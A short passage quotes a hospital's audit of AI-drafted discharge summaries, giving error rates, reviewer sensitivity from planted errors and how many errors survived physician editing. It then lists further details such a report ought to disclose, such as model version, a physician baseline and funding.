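"We drew 1,120 discharge summaries at random from all those the system drafted in March, one per patient, with no exclusions. Two physicians independently checked each unedited draft against the full record, and a third settled disagreements. They found an error that could change the patient's care in 34 drafts (3.0%, 95% interval 2.2% to 4.2%), and four of these errors could have caused severe harm. The same reviewers found 24 of 40 errors that we had planted in other drafts, so the true rate is probably higher. After the treating physicians edited the drafts, 22 of the 34 still contained the error."

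The hospital should also report the model version and prompt, the error rate for physicians doing the same task, and the threshold it set beforehand. It should say who paid for the review and whether the reviewers had any stake in the product. Publishing anonymised descriptions of the errors would let other hospitals judge whether they would have classified them the same way.
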